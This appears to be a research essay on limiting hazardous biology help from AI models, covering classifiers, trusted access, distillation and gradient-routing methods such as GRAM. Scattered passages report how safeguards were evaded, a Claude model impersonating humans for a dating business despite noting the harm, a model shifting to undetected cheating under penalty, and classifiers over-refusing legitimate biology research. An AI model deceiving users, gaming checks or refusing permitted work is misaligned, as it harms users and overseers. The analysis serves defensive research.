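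But exposure can also create a tendency. Toxic training data made Li and colleagues' models more abusive until the models were steered. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how often the model later misbehaves, and that these differences persisted after further training on more than 700 million tokens of quiz questions and programming. So even for tendencies, the hypothesis supports adding an explanation or label to harmful text more than leaving the text unchanged.

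The results on selective refusal fit O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis less well. Medicine and hazardous biology are both bodies of knowledge, yet document filtering made refusal harder to teach in medicine, and Lee and colleagues' models refused more precisely when they knew more hazardous biology. The hypothesis is mainly about whether a model can be made to do harm, while these experiments also measure whether it turns away honest users. Deleting knowledge could make a model harder to misuse but more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

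Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with a model pretrained on filtered data, which would be the most direct test. Such a model would probably be worse at distinguishing a vaccine designer's question from a dangerous one, judging by the trouble filtered models had with branches of medicine in Rathi and Radford's experiment. It would also reveal less when it confused the two.

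## How well do restrictions on use hold?

The best restrictions on closed models now stop most attempts to extract clearly dangerous answers, and they are cheap to run. They work much less well on research whose purpose is unclear, and most stop working once someone else has the weights. Developers have relied on them more as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

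### What each layer can detect

Refusal training works inside the model, which reads the whole conversation before it answers. Token Inoculation, which ties hazardous answers to a hidden marker, is a more elaborate version. Both are weak because the model that decides whether to refuse is the same model an attacker is trying to mislead. The conversation also may not reveal the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a business that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps while advertising its service as fully human. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of those exchanges, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but carried on.

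Separate classifiers, like those that filter training data, can check requests, answers or both. Someone who gets the main model to answer must still evade the classifier. Suppose refusal training stops 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a classifier catches 95% of whatever it checks. If the two fail independently, 5 requests succeed. But the 100 requests that got past the model may be the ones that most resemble ordinary science, which are also the hardest for the classifier to catch. If it catches half of those, 50 succeed.

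Account monitoring checks for patterns across many conversations and uses facts such as where a user connects from. It can expose a project that no single message would reveal. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods with military uses, through price enquiries and supplier searches that each looked ordinary. However, monitoring often catches misuse only after the model has helped, and it can mistake someone using stolen credentials for the real customer. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

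Before giving someone *trusted access* to a less restricted service, the developer learns things that a classifier can't detect, such as where the person works and what they plan to do. But the developer still can't see what an approved user does with an answer.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block, and used it to generate many training examples. The answer classifier checks each response as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In tests on machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. They increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

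A classifier that reads only the answer can miss its meaning. "Yes, the second one" can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore has an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

Running an exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a classifier that needs less compute screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 50, and 2% of exchanges reach the second, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per exchange instead of 50. But a harmful exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. Perez and Sharma also use *linear probes*, which are linear predictors applied to the main model's internal activity. A probe needs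 little extra compute because the model has already produced that activity to answer.

The complete system used one-fortieth as much computing power as the researchers' baseline exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

That is strong evidence against a single trick that gets the model to answer everything, which the researchers set out to prevent. It doesn't show how many attacks got useful answers to one or two of the questions. A weapons project would probably need many answers, but someone who already has most of the necessary skills might need only one.

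The refusal rate is also an average over all users, including people asking for recipes or help with code. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, the overall rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% for biology requests.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests about biology, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

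true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000.

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are true, and five of the 100 harmful requests still get through. Catching all 100 would barely change the share of alarms that are true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise that share to about 16%, with 95 true alarms and 500 false ones.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If it passes the request to a weaker model, one honest request in 200 would get a worse answer, which many developers would accept. Closing accounts after a single alarm would penalize users for more than 50 honest requests for every harmful one.

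Counting alarms by account can help a great deal. Suppose 100,000 users send ten requests each, and ten of those users send all the harmful ones. If the filter's errors are independent and the developer investigates only accounts with three or more alarms, it will investigate nearly all of the ten and only one or two of the 99,990 honest users.

In practice, a filter's errors are not independent. A virologist asks about viruses every day, so her harmless requests may set off the filter repeatedly, while a dishonest user can spread requests over many accounts. Repeated alarms are therefore better evidence of a user's field of work than of their intent.

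### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and might significantly help someone develop a weapon. When a classifier detects a restricted request, it passes the request to a less capable model, which responds instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected strongly to having questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity rerouted.

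In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%. People could now use Fable 5 to understand their symptoms or interpret laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But the classifier still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The update would probably not have helped a vaccine designer asking about surface proteins.

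Anthropic argues that harmful and beneficial work can look alike in these fields. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. The company also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary. The August update mainly narrowed this margin.

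The choice of what to block can affect honest users more than the classifier's technical quality does. Anthropic's researchers reported a refusal rate of 0.05% in January, but the company later chose to block nearly a whole science. The 85% figure also doesn't measure how much harmful or dual-use research the new classifier misses. Anthropic gives no figure for that, though it says it checked that the classifier would still generally detect such research.

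### Who gets more access

Besides trusted access to its main models, OpenAI has a separate scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. When it launched in April 2026, only selected business customers could use it. They had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research, and maintaining strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since 11 September. A third scheme offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

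Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Its separate security programme, described in *Cyber Verification Program*, has had three levels of access since October 2026 and blocks fewer requests from approved users.

Approved users can also get Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, so the two differ in their safeguards rather than in what the model knows. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards therefore seem to hinder science as a whole only slightly, though they may greatly hinder the few researchers whose work they cover. Other developers are trying to enforce such differences in access inside the weights,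 by switching off parts of a model for some users.

Approval usually comes with monitoring. Mythos users must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. Anthropic also requires data retention in the security programme, with exemptions for some organisations. Retention can be a serious obstacle for a drug company with unpublished research or a team handling security flaws in a client's systems. Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated checks on records kept in the customer's own storage.

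These rules favour established institutions. A large drug company can document its security controls more easily than a student can, and OpenAI's schemes are for organisations.

### Misuse and uncertain intent

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how these layers worked against people trying to get around them. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology, none of which involved Fable or Mythos models.

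In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could help vaccine developers, but the application came from civilian researchers who planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not operate. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later began using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude went on to help edit write-ups of the chikungunya research.

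In a second case, classifiers limited the help a user received but did not prevent it. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, all the exchanges used two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company judges that these models provided mostly clerical help with data, study design and ideas.

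The other three cases went largely unblocked. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but knowing what the gene does could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. In the other two, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals. Anthropic says it designed its classifier to let this work through, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

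Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. The figure is not a count of weapons projects, and it is weak evidence about misuse by anyone outside those institutions.

The company does not claim that the scientists in its five cases intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called the findings "chilling examples". Research can be alarming even if nobody doing it wants a weapon. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a programme today worked the same way, a researcher could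 describe the purpose of her work sincerely and still be wrong.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot by itself allow beneficial research while preventing harmful research, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support the first conclusion well but the second less well, because several of the people involved were working scientists at real institutions, whose credentials might satisfy a careful reviewer. Trusted access would still let a developer refuse particular institutions and hold the others to agreed conditions. Anthropic also sells such access, so it is not a neutral judge.

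In mid-2026 the US government said it had found a way to jailbreak the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it imposed export controls on both, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. One successful jailbreak proves that safeguards are incomplete, but it doesn't show how often they fail. It is also a reason for caution about the 1,700 hours of testing in which nobody fully defeated the newer classifiers, because a different team may think of an attack the first one missed.

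### Copies beyond the developer's control

None of these layers offers much protection once someone else has the weights, as with any open-weight model. Someone without the weights can still copy much of a model's ability by distillation, training another model on its answers. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes the largest, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba.

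Blocking dangerous answers gives limited protection against this kind of copying. Anthropic found that distilling one of the most advanced models can help another model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The student model learns to reason better in general, which helps it in those subjects too, but it does not acquire the original model's safeguards. These are a company's findings about its competitors, but they fit the evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became much better at hacking even with security material filtered out of its later training.

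### Adjustment, records and exceptions

When a model stays under its developer's control, restrictions on use have an advantage over deletion because the developer can adjust them without retraining the main model. Anthropic moved the boundary of Fable 5's restrictions within weeks of launch, and it introduced new classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development after investigating misuse. It also pays outsiders who report flaws in its classifiers. If Anthropic had filtered virology out of the training data instead, correcting a mistake would have required further training of the model itself.

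Restrictions can also produce useful records. The blocked chikungunya application led Anthropic to a service with dozens of other users, and the company shared what it learned with governments and other AI developers. A model that knew no virology might have written a poor application without prompting an investigation. The same records also let a private company see unpublished science, including the work of people it does not accuse of anything.

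The clearest advantage of restricting use is that a developer can make exceptions, such as giving a vaccine laboratory capabilities that it withholds from the public, without building a second model. But an approved account is worth more to a thief, and its holder can lose access suddenly. Vetted customers lost access to Mythos 5 for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations only after the US government agreed. A laboratory running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept working.

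## Can one model keep the knowledge for some users and withhold it from others?

Trusted access usually changes the safeguards around a model but leaves the knowledge inside it, so a jailbreak can still extract what the public version is meant to withhold. Some researchers are trying to store the knowledge of each hazardous subject in its own set of weights, which the developer can switch off for most users and leave on for a few. In models of up to 5 billion weights, this has worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each group of users, at least against a weak attacker.

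### Choosing where a model learns

A neural network normally spreads what it learns across all its weights. At each training step, software calculates a *gradient* for every weight, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed. It then adjusts the weight to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments depending on what the text is about. In its simplest form, the rule is

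new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient.

The mask is 1 for weights that are allowed to learn from the text and 0 for all others. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. The weight falls to 0.48 if its mask is 1 and stays at 0.50 if its mask is 0. If only a reserved group of weights is allowed to learn from virology papers, knowledge of virology should collect in that group. The developer can later remove it by setting those weights to zero.

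The method also captures related text that nobody marked. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal lists, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number. They call this *absorption* and suggest that once the reserved weights have learned something useful about a subject, the model also uses them on unmarked text about it. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, so the other weights have less to learn from it.

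An early attempt to isolate virology had mixed results. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "antibodies" and "vaccine", to a reserved set of weights. Switching off those weights damaged the model's predictions of general web text even more than its predictions of hazardous biology papers. After the researchers repaired the model with a little general training and then retrained it on two hazardous documents, its prediction error was still 0.182 above the original level on hazardous biology and 0.032 above it on general text. The model therefore lost some virology in particular, but retraining on two documents is a very weak test of whether an attacker could recover it.

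### A Wikipedia model without biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version called *selective gradient masking*. The original method blocks gradients partway through the network, which also alters the adjustments to other weights. The new version calculates every gradient normally and then discards the ones for the general weights. It handles three groups of text differently:

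- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights switched off, so that the general weights learn to work without them.
- The remaining text trains the whole model in the usual way.

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved 2–3% of each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows what share of its full training computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text as well as these models do.

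| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Wide filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the training time saved by filtering was used on other articles. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter. It preserved much more of the neighbouring subjects than the wide filter, but much less than the narrow one. Unlike a document filter, masking can keep a medical article while sending some of its biology to the reserved weights.

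Absorption makes masking less sensitive to labelling mistakes. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they switched off the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage was lower for larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million weights.

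The biology knowledge was also hard to restore. The masked model needed 350 steps of retraining to reach an ordinary model's level, the same number as with the wide filter, while a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 50. Some of the masked model's resistance may have come from being slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that were equally weak on general knowledge, the masked model's recovery eventually matched that of the narrowly filtered model.

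For access control, the version with biology switched on matters just as much, and it performed poorly at biology. An ordinary model could match it with 15% of the training, so a trusted biologist would have received a bad assistant. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights raised this figure to 70%, but it also raised the share of biology the model kept after removal from 1% to 12%. Isolating knowledge well may make it less useful to the people allowed to have it.

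### GRAM

The modular method of Roland and colleagues, published in July 2026, is meant to serve both groups of users well. Its name, GRAM, stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the model has a large *core* and four small *modules*, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The programming language Lisp stood in for specialised code. If h is the list of numbers entering this part of a layer, the output is

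core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + m₃ × module₃(h) + m₄ × module₄(h),

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core in the main experiment.

Training processes text in batches, and GRAM has two kinds:

- In a *core batch* of general text, the core makes predictions and learns from its errors. In a fifth of these batches a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core works well with or without modules.
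- In an *auxiliary batch*, such as one of virology papers, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from only half of such batches.

Some virology therefore reaches the core by design. Roland and colleagues explored this compromise in a small model trained on children's stories, using topics such as alien encounters as stand-ins for dangerous subjects. Letting the core learn from every auxiliary batch improved the model on both the topics it was meant to keep and the ones it was meant to lose.

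They measure both effects with a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the result / the ordinary model's full training.

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and its prediction error on virology papers is 2.4 after 50,000 steps and 2.2 at the end. If a GRAM model has an error of 2.4 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 0.5, because the ordinary model reached that error in half the steps. General text teaches a model grammar and basic science, which help it predict virology papers, so even a model trained on no virology papers has a ratio above zero. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model has half the virology knowledge, and the fair comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

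The children's stories allow that comparison, and the researchers also tested two other methods. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that they trained on each topic after training the main model without that topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The table shows compute ratios, and its last column gives the result after the researchers retrained each model on a small sample of the removed topics.

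| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were almost the same as filtering's. The unlearned model recovered nearly all of the removed knowledge. The adapters seem to have removed the most, but their core model was also weaker at everything else.

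The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of the four subjects. One training run produced five *capability profiles*: the core alone, and the core with each of the four modules. These performed about as well as five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computing power to train. MaxEnt again failed to withstand retraining.

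LoRA adapters are a more familiar technique and did about as well as GRAM in this test, but GRAM had two advantages. Its four modules still worked when switched on together, although the researchers had never trained the model that way, whereas combining the adapters worsened performance on each subject. Four modules can therefore give sixteen configurations instead of five. GRAM also did better when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled virology as general text. The researchers had to make the modules much smaller to get this result.

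### A weak attacker

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven sizes of model, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects and recovered less after retraining, but they still performed better on those subjects than smaller models did. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

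The retraining test was mild. The imagined attacker had 512 passages from each removed subject, or about half a million tokens, and could train on them repeatedly. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 600 times as much text. Half a million tokens is a reasonable guess at what a novice might gather, but a virology laboratory or a government could easily collect more.

The size of the sample also helps explain why larger models seemed more resistant. The researchers gave larger models more training data but kept the attacker's sample the same. The sample was about a fifth the size of the virology text used to train the smallest model, but about 0.2% of that used for the largest. The experiment can't rule out that an attacker whose resources grew with the model would have found the larger models no harder to retrain.

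### Private experts

GRAM determines where knowledge goes during training, but a developer also needs a reliable way to switch modules on and off for each request. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) built one for *mixture-of-experts* models, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring ones.

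Huang and Singh took a finished model with 30 billion weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and froze it. They then added 16 private experts to each of two layers and trained only these and the part of the router that chooses among them. When a request arrives, a separate identity system sends a yes-or-no signal saying whether the user has permission. The software then calculates

adjusted score = router's score + mask,

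where the mask is 0 for experts the user may reach and −∞ for the rest. An expert with a score of −∞ can never be among the highest. Approved users get only the private experts in those two layers, and everyone else gets only the public ones. Nothing in the prompt can alter the signal, so a user who claims to be an administrator gains nothing. If the signal is missing or garbled, the software denies access.

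This design guarantees that private experts will not run for an unapproved user, as long as nobody has compromised the identity system, the software or the servers. To check the implementation for mistakes, Huang and Singh tried 64 scenarios, including impersonation and batches that mixed approved and unapproved requests. The software should have denied access 96 times, and no private expert ran in any of those cases. However, when they put a LoRA adapter behind a similar switch, parts of it ran 1,225 times for requests that should have been denied. That was only 0.04% of the number of runs for approved requests, but it shows that a software switch does not always stop the weights behind it from running.

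The design cannot guarantee that the private experts are useful. Huang and Singh trained them to operate external software tools, with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 56% to 61% on tasks like those in the training data and from 50.7% to 72.0% on a new set of tasks. On a third set, which they had kept sealed until the end, accuracy went from 15.0% to 14.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

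Blocking some experts does not guarantee that the public experts lack the restricted ability. If the original model had already learned virology, blocking newly added virology experts would leave that knowledge available to everyone. A developer would first have to filter virology out of the public part or isolate it with a method like GRAM. Even with GRAM, deleting a module ensures only that the module cannot run, and a developer can find out how much virology remains in the core only by testing it.

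Switching weights off also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous material that a user pastes into the conversation. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to share this weakness with models trained on filtered data.

### Labels and overlapping subjects

Both routing and filtering require someone to decide which text is dangerous. Absorption helps when labels are missing at random, as in the experiments on Spanish and on GRAM, but real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A classifier that relies on virology vocabulary might miss every document in another language, or every paper that describes a dangerous technique under a harmless name. The reserved weights might then never learn enough about that material to absorb it.

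Some evidence suggests that routing can work even when a monitor systematically misses some cases, although this evidence concerns cheating, not hazardous knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat at in three ways, only one of which their monitor could detect. When they penalised the detected cheating, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the detected cases to removable weights and deleted those weights after training, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. They also applied a version of the method to a model with 32 billion weights, the largest in these routing experiments.

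Overlap between subjects is harder to handle, as the question about viral surface proteins shows. If the answer goes into the virology module, the public assistant can't help students with it, but if it stays in the core, the restriction is incomplete. Because vaccine design and immune evasion can depend on the same facts, no division of the weights can fully separate them. Cloud and colleagues hope only that routing allows a better trade-off than filtering, which may have to discard much ordinary biology.

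As with unlearning and filtering, a model might also rebuild a removed skill from the general knowledge that remains. The GRAM experiments would probably not detect this, because they measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. The models also had not received the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that training would weaken the separation.

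Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models. A developer would have to commit to the design before an expensive training run, without knowing whether the results at 5 billion weights would hold in a larger model.

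### Stolen weights and the choice of users

A thief who copied a complete GRAM model would get every module and could switch them all on. Private experts have the same weakness, since the developer's software enforces the signal that protects them. To reduce this risk, a developer could keep the virology module off the machines that serve the public and store it somewhere more secure. Someone who stole only the core would then have to retrain it to add the virology knowledge, as with a filtered model.

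Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the dangerous modules before releasing a model's weights. Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models mentioned modular training as a possible way to make such models safer. For people who download the model, however, this amounts to deletion. A hospital laboratory that wanted the virology module would have to get it from the developer, and any copy the developer sent would be only as secure as the laboratory.

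When the developer keeps the weights, it can use modules to give users narrower permissions. A security company could have the cybersecurity module without the virology one. Roland and colleagues also found that they could turn a module up gradually, by setting its m between 0 and 1, without affecting general performance. But the developer still has to vet users and monitor what they do.

Someone other than the developer may set the rules for approval. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported that the US government decided when to lift the export controls on the model. A government could similarly restrict individual modules, for example by reserving virology for domestic laboratories. Huang and Singh warn that tiers of access can entrench unfair or opaque restrictions. Their mechanism would enforce these as reliably as fair ones, but they recommend letting refused users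 appeal.
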